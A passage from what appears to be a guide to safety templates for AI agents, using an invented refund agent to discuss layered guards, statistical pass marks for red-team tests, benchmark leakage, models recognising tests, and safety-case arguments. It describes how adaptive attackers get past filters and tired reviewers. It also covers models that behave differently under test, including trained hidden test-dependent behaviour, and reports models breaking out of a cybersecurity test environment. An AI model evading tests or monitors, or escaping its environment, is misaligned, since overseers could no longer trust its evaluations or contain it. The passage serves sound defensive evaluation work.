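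A guard's performance can also vary by language. In the *YuFeng-XGuard* comparison, which comes from the maker of one of the guards, Llama Guard 3 scored 66.9 in English and 80.0 in Arabic. The comparison includes no separate figure for Dutch, the language of most of the refund agent's customers, so the retailer would have to collect Dutch examples itself.

Adaptive attackers have defeated many published defences, and the largest developers' systems are also vulnerable. According to the British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system the institute tested was vulnerable to some form of bypass. However, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations.

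### Adding a second guard

Suppose the retailer adds another filter that also misses 5% of attacks. If the two filters make independent mistakes, 0.25% of attacks get past both, or about one every 40 days. If the new filter misses 60% of what the old one missed, 3% get past both, or about two emails a week. Either way, false alarms can nearly double, because each filter can hold an email on its own.

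Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this overlap on 1,119 actions that an agent might propose. One gate was a set of 174 text patterns, and four others were language models acting as judges. Two judges that each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions missed 5.2% together, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. The patterns alone missed 13.4%, but the patterns and a judge together missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

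Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent guards:

n = ln(P) / ln(g)

P is the joint miss rate, and g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. Two fully independent guards give n = 2. The two judges give about 1.3, and the patterns combined with a judge give about 2.1. The retailer's two overlapping filters would give 1.2, a small gain for the price of a second filter.

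A gate's accuracy when tested alone is a poor guide to what it adds to other gates. With escalations to a person counted as misses, an extra set of patterns for cloud systems lowered the pattern gate's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it caught nothing more once three judges were also in place. These results favour the patterns, because their developers had tuned them on part of the data. On an outside set, the patterns missed 52.9%. Yang also did not test against an adaptive attacker, who could look for actions that get past both gates.

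Buying the second filter from another vendor may not help much, since some attacks are hard for every guard. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) attributes 71% to 83% of the overlap among seven safeguards to the difficulty of the cases. Better models may overlap more, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that accurate models are especially likely to give the same answer when both are wrong.

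Adding many more judges has the same limitation. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine language models was equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones on a test of 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

A second guard that uses different information from the first seems more promising. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of their probe and a classifier were more independent than those of two classifiers. For the refund agent, this again favours pairing the email filter with code that never reads the email, such as the parcel check. A template should require the guards' joint miss rate, measured on the same attacks, as well as each guard's score.

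### Delay, cost and tired approvers

Extra guards slow the system down, but this matters less for email than for chat. A customer who waits an hour for a reply won't notice a guard that takes ten seconds. OpenAI sometimes lets its reasoning guard finish after the user has seen the answer, to avoid delaying the answer. The retailer could do this for a harmless acknowledgement, but should wait for the guard to finish before it pays.

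False alarms add up over a task. The refund agent might screen the email, the order record, the parcel record and its own reply. If each screening has an independent 1% false alarm rate, about 3.9% of honest requests will stall, or 390 a day instead of the 100 expected from a single screening. In Liu's AgentDojo test, one detector flagged 30.1% of harmless tool outputs, which would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. The template should therefore set its false alarm budget per customer request.

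Somebody then has to read the held emails. At three minutes each, 109 alarms a day take about five and a half hours, while 400 take about 20. *Safety-Flag* tests sending reviewers the items on which the model is least confident. With half the items sent to reviewers, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Google's Gemma 2, but was still 24.7% for another model, OLMo 2, whose confidence was a poorer guide to its mistakes. Reviewing half of the retailer's mail would take 250 staff hours a day, so the retailer could send only a small fraction to reviewers.

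Reviewers also miss attacks. If eleven of every twelve held emails are harmless, a tired clerk who releases everything is usually right. If staff wrongly release a fifth of the attacks the filter holds, the combined miss rate of the filter and staff is 5% + 95% × 20% = 24%, far worse than the 5% on the filter's test report.

The override rate that Khan and colleagues want to record could reveal this. About 9% of the held emails should be real attacks, so a clerk who releases 99% of the held emails is probably not reading carefully. The retailer could also plant a few known attacks among the held emails each week and count how many the staff release.

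Builders may also hide misses by escalating more cases. In Yang's study, one judge returned "review" for 47 of 560 dangerous actions. Five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether Yang counted those results as catches or misses. A template should count as catches only the share of escalated dangerous actions that reviewers stop.

### Guard requirements by tier

Higher tiers should tighten the fixed limits first, because these work as well against new attacks as against familiar ones. The table extends the three levels used for the refund agent's architecture, again with invented entries.

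| Guard | Agent only drafts replies | Refunds up to €200 | Refunds up to €20,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permission limit | Read-only account | Own account that can submit refund forms | The same, with a separate account for the payment code |
| Action gate | Not applicable | Code checks every refund and caps the daily total | The same, with a day's delay before payment |
| Input filter | Recommended | Required, with at most 1% of honest requests held | Required, with the joint miss rate of filter and gate on record |
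| Output filter | No recommendation | Required for free-text replies | Required for all replies |
| Human approval | Staff send every reply | Staff decide held cases | Staff approve every payment, and the retailer tests them with planted attacks |
| Live monitoring | Weekly sample | Automatic halt within 40 seconds | Automatic halt, plus a person on call |
| Fallback | Staff write the replies | Agent drafts but cannot pay | The same, until a manager restarts payments |

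The halt time doesn't shrink in the last column, because a single wrong payment of €20,000 would exceed the retailer's €1,000 limit however quickly the system stopped. The one-day delay before payment covers that case. The input filter's miss rate has no fixed maximum in any column, because a figure such as 5% means little unless the template specifies the attacks, language and number of test emails used to measure it.

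## Setting checks and pass marks

A retailer needs other results besides a guard's miss rate before it lets the refund agent pay customers. The template also has to specify which checks to run at each point, how many tests each check needs, and how many failures it allows.

### Which check comes when

Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, propose a six-phase lifecycle for agents. Each phase ends at a gate, and a system that doesn't pass returns to the previous phase. The table summarizes the lifecycle's documents and gate criteria and adds invented entries for the refund agent.

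| Phase | Some required documents | Gate criteria | Refund agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | Risk assessment, threat model, compliance checklist | Confirmed risk tier, reviewed threat model, agreed oversight requirements | The threat model treats customers as possible attackers |
| Design | Architecture specification, matrix of tool permissions, oversight plan | Successful safety and privacy reviews, approved permissions | A reviewer confirms that the agent's account can't edit bank details |
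| Training | Record of data sources, safety results | Success on held-out scenarios, robustness above a threshold | The model's developer supplies the results |
| Evaluation | Report on simulated attacks, benchmark results, register of remaining risks | No unresolved critical failures, thresholds met, remaining risks accepted by the responsible party | 1,000 ordinary requests and 3,000 malicious emails |
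| Deployment | Monitoring configuration, incident-response plan | Successful staging tests, active monitoring, a way to roll back | Two weeks on 5% of the mail, with staff approving every refund |
| Monitoring | Incident logs, periodic evaluation reports | Incident rate below a threshold, evaluations on schedule | Planted attacks every week |

The design review comes early because a reviewer can find an excessive permission in an afternoon, before anyone has written a test email. The evaluation phase needs both capability tests and misuse tests, run on the same version of the agent. An agent that rejects every request would pass all the misuse tests because it never pays anyone.

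A named person makes the release decision and has to accept the remaining risks in writing. Syed and colleagues want more evidence at higher tiers, from self-assessment for low-risk agents to formal safety analysis and independent attack testing for critical ones. But they state that nobody has validated the lifecycle in practice. Their gates include "thresholds" but no numbers, so a template author who borrows the sequence has to set the pass marks.

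### Measuring whole tasks

An agent can write a perfectly polite reply after paying the wrong person, so its tests have to cover every step it takes. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, define several measures for this:

- Unsafe-action rate: the share of steps that break a safety rule. At 20% or more, the agent gets the lowest safety rating and a flag as unsuitable for deployment.
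- Confirmation-gating: the share of high-impact actions that wait for explicit confirmation. Below 80%, the oversight rating can't exceed 1 on a scale from 0 to 4.
- Interruptibility: the share of stop signals after which the agent halts cleanly.
- Override success: the share of human corrections that the agent applies.
- Error recovery: the share of deliberately introduced faults from which the agent recovers.

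These are sensible things to measure, but the default pass marks are far too lenient for an agent that moves money. Suppose the refund agent takes 20 harmless steps on each request and then pays the wrong person. Its unsafe-action rate is 1 in 21, or 4.8%, which gets the top rating even though every task ends in a wrong payment. A template should measure the share of tasks with at least one violation. The pass mark for confirmation-gating should also be higher where code enforces the approval, because any score under 100% then means the code has a bug. Raza and colleagues expect to revise their thresholds and list calibration for particular uses as future work.

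### From a tolerable failure rate to a pass mark

Let p be the chance that a malicious email succeeds against the agent. If n test emails are independent, the chance that none of them succeeds is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 tests and no successes, the limit is about one in 1,000.

The retailer can work out how many tests it needs from the failure rate it will tolerate. Suppose it receives ten malicious emails a day and can accept one success in 100 days. That is one success in 1,000 attacks, so it needs about 3,000 tests without a success. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact figure as 2,995. A smaller test can easily miss this failure rate. AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and a system with a true failure rate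 of one in 1,000 would pass all of them 59% of the time.

The same formula applies to the trial on 5% of the mail. The trial receives 7,000 emails in two weeks, of which about seven are malicious. If none of the seven succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 35%. The trial is a good way to find ordinary mistakes, which are common, but it provides almost no evidence about how often attacks succeed.

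Testing also becomes impractical for rare and serious harm. If the retailer would tolerate one leaked address in ten years, it would need to test the agent on about 110,000 malicious emails. This is another reason to deny the agent access to other customers' addresses.

A pass mark of zero failures rejects many good systems. *CORE-RL* (2026), on testing policies learned by trial and error, calculates that showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 tests with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two. The table applies the same method to the refund agent's limit of one in 1,000, at 95% confidence.

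| Successful attacks allowed | Tests needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 3,000 | If it is 1 in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3,000 | 37% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 53% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 65% | 97% |

An agent that fails a third as often as the requirement allows would still not pass the zero-failure test more than half the time. When tests are easy to run, it seems better to run more of them and allow one or two failures, as long as none is one that the template rules out completely, such as a payment to a stranger's card.

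A failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) predicts the number of failures in use by multiplying the measured failure rate by the expected number of queries, under three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the next adds failures to refuse, and the broadest adds gibberish. The retailer has to decide in advance whether an unauthorised promise in a reply counts as a successful attack if no money is transferred.

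A 95% confidence level means that an agent with a rate of one in 1,000 or worse would have failed the test at least 95% of the time, not that the agent is 95% likely to be safe. Kaur shows how weak the evidence from a pass can be. If the rate is either one in 1,000 or half that, a clean run of 3,000 tests shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of only about 4.5. If both rates seemed equally likely beforehand, and a wrong release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, a clean run must shift the odds a hundredfold to justify release, which takes 9,204 tests.

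### Where the calculation breaks down

The limit of one in 1,000 holds only if the test emails are independent and resemble the attacks the agent will receive, the agent stays the same, and the graders notice every successful attack. If the graders miss one successful attack in five, the limit rises to one in 800.

Tests usually lack independence because people write them from templates. Kaur corrects for this in a standard way, dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests per template and ρ is the correlation between them. Suppose the retailer writes 120 emails and makes 25 variants of each. If ρ is 0.1, the 3,000 tests count as about 880 independent ones, and the limit rises to about one in 300, or one success a month. Kaur describes the correction as approximate, so a careful tester would model the correlation directly.

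Unrepresentative tests do more damage, because passing every test puts no limit on failures in use unless there is some reason to think the tests resemble use. Suppose 5% of real attacks use a trick that is missing from the tests and always works. The agent could pass all 3,000 tests and still fall to an attack every other day. Kaur found that the prompts in two popular collections of harmful requests were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. Those queries represent ordinary use, though, and real attacks may be more like the collections. There seems to be no large public sample of real attacks to check against.

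The calculation also fails against an adaptive attacker, because the ten emails a day are not ten random draws if one person writes them all and learns from each reply. Once that person finds an email that works, they will send it again until somebody notices. Kaur therefore counts a whole campaign by a skilled tester as one trial, even if it includes a hundred attempts. If three testers each attack the agent for a week and all fail, the 95% upper limit on a campaign's chance of success is 63%, however many emails they sent.

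Campaigns can still be very informative if the testers are good. Kaur suggests trying the testers first on a system known to be vulnerable. If they break such a system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, a single failed campaign multiplies the odds that the agent is acceptable by nine. If they would break an acceptable system 85% of the time, the factor is only 1.5. A high success rate on vulnerable systems therefore isn't enough, because the rate on acceptable systems must also be much lower.

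Attackers can also accumulate progress across attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a four-step task in which an AI agent has tried each step ten times in testing and failed every time. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, these results support, with 97.5% confidence, at least 169 attempts in use before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. If it keeps each step it has passed, they support only 10. The same reasoning should apply to a fraudster who attacks the refund agent. Someone who gets a valid order number from one reply still has it when the next email fails, so the template should include a question about what an attacker keeps after a failed attempt.

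### Testing until something passes

An agent with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-email test by luck. If the developers reword its instructions after each failed test and try again on fresh emails, the chance that at least one version passes rises to 51% within 14 attempts, even if the rewording makes the agent no safer. A report on only the last attempt would look the same as a report on an agent that passed the first time.

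Reusing the same emails is worse, because developers will fix the system's handling of the particular emails that got through, and the test will then measure how well they did that.

Kaur recommends publishing the categories of harm, sampling method and decision rule before testing. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that a rule chosen after seeing the results needs a separate calculation. A template can allow retries by making each one harder to pass. If the permitted chance of a lucky pass is 2.5% on the first attempt and halves on each later one, the total chance stays below 5% however many attempts the developers make. The first attempt then needs about 3,700 clean tests, and each later attempt needs about 700 more than the one before. The developers must also record every attempt, including those they abandon.

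### Leaked test material

Models learn from enormous amounts of text, which may include the tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured this in four base models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then reproduced other questions from the same test, with the answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, including one problem with its original typo.

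Marking every leaked item as wrong lowered the models' average scores on 20 benchmarks by 1.3 to 16.6 points, and ERNIE fell from first place to last. The correction is rough because a model might have solved some of the leaked items anyway, and because the researchers counted only exact copies, so they will have missed paraphrases.

They also repeated a comparison by Lo and Lo, who had changed the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar coding tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13.3 points lower on the changed tasks than on the originals, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 15.8 points lower. The drop could be partly because the changes made the tasks harder, but both models evidently did better on the versions they were more likely to have seen.

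Keeping a test private helps less than one might expect. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five ways in which answers reach a model:

- The test items are in its training data.
- The items are private, but their source material is public, as when a retailer bases its test emails on published fraud cases.
- The tested event became public before training ended. This matters for forecasting tests and hardly at all for refunds.
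- The items are new but follow a familiar pattern.
- The model finds the answer during the test, for example because the test orders carry the label "fraud" in the database.

Keeping a test private prevents only direct leakage of its items. A model may already have seen the material the items were drawn from, so testers also have to control where the items come from. They have to vary each item in case the model recognizes familiar patterns. To stop a model from finding answers during the test, they have to isolate it and read its logs. Isolation can fail, as it did in July 2026, when models broke out of the closed environment used for a cybersecurity test.

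### Weak attempts to find a weakness

A clean misuse test may mean only that the testers didn't try hard. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gives an example. When Kimi K3.1 Pro worked normally, it mentioned hidden grading rules, which its instructions didn't contain, on 14.3% of tasks. When the researchers wrote the start of its reasoning for it, to make it list its instructions, it mentioned such rules on 51.5%. A tester who used only the first method would have missed most of these cases.

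Even small differences in how questions are worded can affect a model's score. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether a transcript came from a test or from real use. Using the same questions for every model, instead of the best ones for each, lowered scores by up to 0.08 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Readers of test reports usually can't judge how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. In an audit of 41 documents, Angulo and colleagues found that 13% reported this effort, although the two people who coded the documents often disagreed. A template should require reports to state the hours spent, the number of attempts, the tools used and the testers' success rate against a vulnerable system.

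### Models that recognise a test

Li and colleagues found that all twelve models they examined could tell tests from real use. The models' scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 on the same scale, and the newest model from each commercial developer did best. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

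It is much less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that models may behave better when they detect a test, but may also comply with harmful requests more readily if they think nothing real is at stake. The effect seems to depend on what the model thinks the test is for. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply when its reasoning mentioned a test of its abilities than when it mentioned a test of its safety. This correlation may arise because harmful-looking requests prompt both thoughts of safety and refusals. In the closest thing to a controlled comparison, a sentence about a safety test raised refusals by only 3.9 points, and a sentence about an ability test had no clear effect.

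Other evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument* summarises work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds only weak links between detecting a test and acting on it, though it studied behaviour in depth in a single model. But when Anthropic suppressed one internal signal of test recognition in a Claude model, misaligned behaviour rose moderately, according to company documentation that Ivanov quotes on the forum LessWrong.

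Looking for suspicious remarks in a model's reasoning is not a reliable safeguard. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to follow a harmless coding habit more often in tests than in use. After they removed every detectable mention of testing from the reasoning, a gap of 7.0% remained in their main model and 65.3% in a smaller one. Because they trained the gap in deliberately, the result shows that such behaviour can stay hidden, but not how common it is.

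The average effect in current models is probably small, but a template shouldn't rely on that, because models are getting better at spotting tests. The refund agent's tests could use realistic order numbers and mix malicious emails with ordinary ones. The retailer could then ask the underlying model to sort test emails from real ones. If it does little better than guessing, a good result is less likely to be due to recognition. The retailer could also plant attacks in live mail. An agent that does much worse on those than it did before release may have recognised the original test. Limits in ordinary code work the same way whether or not the model suspects a test.

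### Public and private tests

A fixed public test lets two retailers compare their agents and lets outsiders find mistakes in the questions, but it becomes less useful as it ages. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items leak first, so the useful information in an old test comes increasingly from its hardest items.

Private tests that change are harder to train for, but their users have to trust whoever writes them, and a score of 95% on this year's version may not be comparable with 95% on last year's. Test writers can make scores more comparable by reusing some private items from one version to the next.

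A template should use both public and private test sets and report the difference in scores. The public set would allow comparison, while an independent body could keep the private set for the release decision, as Kaur suggests. It would also help to fix a set of harmless changes in advance, such as new names and amounts, and publish scores on the original and changed items together, as Angulo and colleagues propose. If an agent stops 99% of the public frauds but 80% of the same frauds with new names, the pass mark should apply to the 80%.

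The template also needs a rule for discarding a leaked test. Raza and colleagues void a benchmark when at least 40% of it has leaked, which seems too lenient. If 39% has leaked, a model that has memorized the leaked items and can solve half of the rest would score about 70%.

The table below uses the refund agent's three levels to illustrate how checks could become more numerous, more independent and more severe as the tier rises. The numbers are invented, except for the limits that follow from them, and those limits hold only if the tests are independent and representative.

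| Check | Agent only drafts replies | Refunds up to €200 | Refunds up to €20,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design review | A colleague of the developers | A security engineer from another team | An outside specialist |
| Ordinary requests | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Malicious emails with no success | 300 (limit: 1 in 100) | 3,000 (1 in 1,000) | 10,000 (about 1 in 3,300) |
| Source of the malicious emails | Public set | Half public, half private | Public set for comparison, new private set for the decision |
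| Attack campaigns | None | Three, by staff from other teams | Ten, by outside testers who have first broken a vulnerable system |
| Any one of these fails the agent | A reply with another customer's data | The same, or a payment to a card not on the order | The same, or a payment without approval |
| Retry after a failure | Fresh emails | Fresh emails and a larger test | The same, after an outsider reviews the cause |
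| Limited trial | One week | Two weeks, with staff approving every refund | Three months, with a lower cap at first |
| Planted attacks in use | Monthly | Weekly | Daily |

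## Building the safety argument from reusable parts

Suppose the refund agent passes every check in its template. None of the 3,000 malicious emails succeeded, the design review found no excessive permissions, and the two-week trial went smoothly. The manager approving the release still can't tell from these results whether the agent is safe enough. The email test doesn't check whether the agent wrongly refuses honest customers, and its limit of one success in 1,000 attacks depends on assumptions about real attackers and about what the retailer can tolerate.

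A safety case states and justifies such assumptions. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, point out that test results or a checklist of good practices don't amount to a safety case, because neither explains why the information is sufficient. A safety case also needs objectives, which define "safe enough", and a scope, which sets the conditions under which the argument holds. One of their sample objectives is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people below one in ten million. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

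### Claims, arguments and evidence

Many AI safety cases use a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "a malicious email cannot send money to a stranger's card". Evidence is something people can inspect, such as a test report or the payment code. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) relies mainly on two kinds of argument. Decomposition breaks a claim into smaller ones. The retailer could split "the agent is safe enough" into claims about fraud, leaked data and wrong refusals, but this works only if the list covers all the serious harms. Substitution replaces a claim that can't be tested directly with one that can. The retailer could replace "fraudsters will rarely succeed" with "none of 3,000 test emails succeeded",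 but this works only if the tests resemble real fraud. The safety case includes each of these conditions as a separate claim so that a reviewer can challenge it. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a specific reason to doubt a claim despite the evidence for it.

Retailers that build the same agent will need much the same safety argument, so it makes sense to write most of it once. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to do this. A safety-case template sets out a whole argument, with gaps for the details of a particular system. A pattern is a smaller piece of reasoning for a recurring problem, such as how to judge a system when nobody knows the right answers. A builder can combine several patterns in one case. Both are narrower than a safety template, which also specifies designs, guards and checks.

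### The cyber inability template

Goemans and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the British government's AI institute, wrote a template for arguing that a frontier model would be of little use to a cyberattacker. This is an inability argument, which claims that the model couldn't do the harm even without safeguards. They chose this kind because it is the simplest and best understood. The top claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They didn't put a number on "unacceptable" because they thought nobody could yet measure such risks reliably enough.

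| Step | What the developer has to show | How the step could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the top claim to types of attack | The model gives no real help with known kinds of attack, and the developer would notice and stop new kinds | Harm spreads faster than the monitoring can detect it, or the developer hesitates to withdraw a profitable model |
| From types of attack to risk models | The developer has found the easiest ways to cause harm, each with an attacker, a method and a target | Governments keep some methods of attack secret, so the list omits them |
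| From risk models to proxy tasks | Success on a set of test tasks predicts success in a real attack | Evaluators pick tasks that the model does badly on, or separate scores hide what the skills achieve together |
| From proxy tasks to test settings | The tests cover the ways in which attackers would use the model | The tests leave out a realistic way of using it |
| From test settings to results | The model scores below the pass mark, and the testers tried hard to draw out its abilities | Outsiders build better tools around the model, attackers have better data to train it on, or the model hides what it can do |

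One risk model in the template is a technically minded person without security training who attacks critical national infrastructure. The claim fails if the AI model raises that person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string of characters. The template thus turns a claim about risk to society into a claim about scores on these challenges. To set the pass mark, the developer needs to know how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search. Experiments can measure this, although volunteers may try less hard than real attackers.

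Some of these failures have already happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outsiders have reportedly built software around some models and revealed greater cyber abilities than pre-release tests had found. Results can also depend on the test setting. In a case study in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a model recovered 0 of 9 software bugs on its own and 9 of 9 on the same target with assistance. A developer who had run only the unassisted test would have had strong evidence for the false claim that the model could not be used to recover those bugs.

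### When the model becomes able

For the most capable models, the inability argument no longer works. The AI Security Institute tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a network that would take human experts about 20 hours. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), no model released before 2026 completed it. In April 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the news site The Decoder. A later evaluation raised the figure to 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10. A newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. These results may understate what the models can do, because performance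 in the April test was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens.

A model that can take over a network by itself can also help a non-expert do it, so its developer can't honestly complete the template. Goemans and colleagues name two alternatives for models capable of the harm. The developer can make a control argument, that safeguards prevent the harm, or a trustworthiness argument, that the model consistently chooses not to cause it. Both are harder to make. A control argument depends on the guards and misuse tests described in the previous sections, so it has the same weaknesses against adaptive attackers.

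The safety argument is harder still to build for a model that anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concludes that the ability to break into weakly defended company networks without human help is no longer limited to a small set of closed models. It also reports that safeguards did not stop the model it studied from attempting attacks.

Some developers now compare their model with what attackers already have. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) still uses 50 capture-the-flag challenges to measure cyber ability. But it reserves its "Critical" rating for a model that makes a decisive contribution to serious harm, a contribution attackers couldn't have got from a released open model or from a frontier model without robust safeguards. This comparison is reasonable for a single release, but the standard loosens whenever somebody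 releases a more dangerous model. Ten developers could each show that they had added very little, and attackers could still end up with far better tools than they started with.

### The CSIRO library

Lee and colleagues, at Australia's national science agency CSIRO and the University of Ottawa, wanted parts that would suit many kinds of AI system. They reviewed 112 studies of safety cases, collected up to August 2025. Most cases contained conditional claims backed by tests. Authors often claimed that a system was no worse than some baseline without saying whether anyone had shown the baseline to be safe. They also often left out how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence was. At most a tenth of the studies linked claims to monitoring after release.

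The library sorts claims by how they limit what "safe" means:

- An assertion-based claim calls the system safe outright, or at least as safe as something else. "The agent makes no more mistakes than staff" is one.
- A constrained claim holds only within stated limits, such as text emails from the Dutch and Belgian shops.
- A capability-limited claim depends on something the system cannot do, either because of outside controls or because of the model itself. "The agent's account cannot edit bank details" depends on a control.

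It also has six types of argument:

- Demonstrative: the layers of safeguards together meet the criteria.
- Comparative: the system is no worse than a reference.
- Risk-based: the estimated risk is below a limit, or the system follows a risk framework.
- Causal: the developer has explained an earlier failure and removed its cause.
- Capability-oriented: a control, or the model's own limits, rules out the harm.
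- Normative: the system follows an accepted standard.

The evidence can be tests and user studies, benchmark comparisons, risk models, expert judgement, formal proofs, operating records, or studies of the model's internal workings. Lee and colleagues let the categories overlap on purpose, so two people could label the same argument differently. Some of the sample arguments are also weak. One is that the system follows the company's safety framework and that no system that follows it poses unacceptable risks. This argument depends entirely on the framework, which would need its own safety case.

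The four patterns are more useful, because each starts from a practical problem:

- Discovery-driven evaluation is for systems whose dangers come to light only through testing. The developer argues that controls contain the system, explains and fixes each failure that testers find, and puts a limit on the remaining failure rate.
- Marginal risk without ground truth is for tasks with no agreed right answers. The developer argues that the system is no worse than an accepted alternative.
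- Continuous evolution is for systems that keep changing. The developer argues that each update leaves the system no worse than before.
- Threshold comparison is for systems that must meet several numerical limits. The developer shows that the system meets them and explains which limit has priority if they conflict.

Lee and colleagues applied the marginal-risk pattern to a pilot system for evaluating government tenders. Two officials normally score each bid independently and then settle their differences. The pilot replaced one of them with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which received the bid and the scoring rules but had no training on past decisions. On 200 synthetic tenders, average inconsistency was 3.0% for pairs of officials and 2.8% for an official paired with the model. Lee and colleagues had set a limit of 5%, and they concluded that the agency could safely adopt the new process.

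The trial supports a much narrower conclusion. It measured whether two reviewers agreed, not whether either was right, so an official and a model that both favoured polished writing could agree on the wrong bidder. The improvement of 0.2 points is also tiny, and would amount to less than half a tender in 200 if it referred to whole tenders. The pattern calls for a limit on the difference between the two processes, but the case applies its 5% limit to the new process alone. A process with 4.9% inconsistency would have passed, although that is far worse than the officials' 3.0%. Lee and colleagues define marginal risk to include security, privacy and fairness, yet the argument gives figures only for inconsistency. It also doesn't address the risk that a supplier hides instructions to the model in a bid.

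### A short argument for the refund agent

Lee and colleagues suggest the marginal-risk pattern for conversational agents that replace a human helpdesk, so it should suit the refund agent. The top claim could be that the agent and the staff who take its escalated cases together do no more harm than staff did alone. The evidence in this table is invented.

| Claim | Argument and evidence | Challenge | Outcome |
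| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff alone are a fair standard | Normative: the retailer has accepted their mistakes for years | Nobody ever decided that a 2% error rate was acceptable | Holds once a named manager accepts 2% in writing |
| The agent makes no more wrong decisions than staff | Comparative: 1.5% wrong against 2.0%, in samples of 2,000 | The agent passes the hardest emails to staff | Fails |
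| No email can send money to a card that isn't on the order | Capability-oriented: the payment code refunds only the original card | Could a thief change the card by logging in as the customer? | Holds for email, but the case needs another claim about customer accounts |
| Fraud will cost no more than it did with staff | Risk-based: payments halt when hourly refunds double | Twenty fraudulent emails a day would not trigger the halt | Unresolved, and recorded as a remaining doubt |

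The claim about wrong decisions looks sound at first. Senior clerks recheck 2,000 decisions by the agent and 2,000 earlier ones by staff, without knowing who made them, and find 30 mistakes by the agent and 40 by staff. The retailer had decided in advance to accept an error rate for the agent up to half a percentage point higher than the staff's. The 95% upper limit on how far the agent's rate exceeds the staff's is about 0.2 points, which is within that margin.

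A challenger then points out that the agent hands staff the 15% of emails that don't fit its form. These are the hard ones, and staff used to decide them along with all the others. Of the 2,000 staff decisions, 1,700 concerned emails that fit the form, and staff got 17 of these wrong, or 1.0%. The agent gets 1.5% of such emails wrong. Staff made their other 23 mistakes on the remaining 300 emails, and they will presumably keep making mistakes at that rate. The new process as a whole would therefore get about 2.4% of decisions wrong instead of 2.0%, or about 40 more a day.

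The retailer can improve the agent and test it again on fresh emails, or it can drop the comparison and argue that 2.4% is tolerable, which a named manager would then have to accept. Rewording the claim would not be enough. A template for refund agents should include this challenge, so that the next retailer compares like with like from the start. Well-chosen challenges may be more useful to other retailers than the argument, since each retailer has to collect its own evidence.

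The retailer can say very little about the model inside the agent. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to build a safety case for an imaginary robot company that uses an AI coding agent. They found that customers would benefit from a ready-made safety case for the model as a component, but frontier developers don't currently supply one. The retailer's argument has to hold even if the model misbehaves, so the claim about cards relies only on the payment code.

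### Safe by design or safe on test

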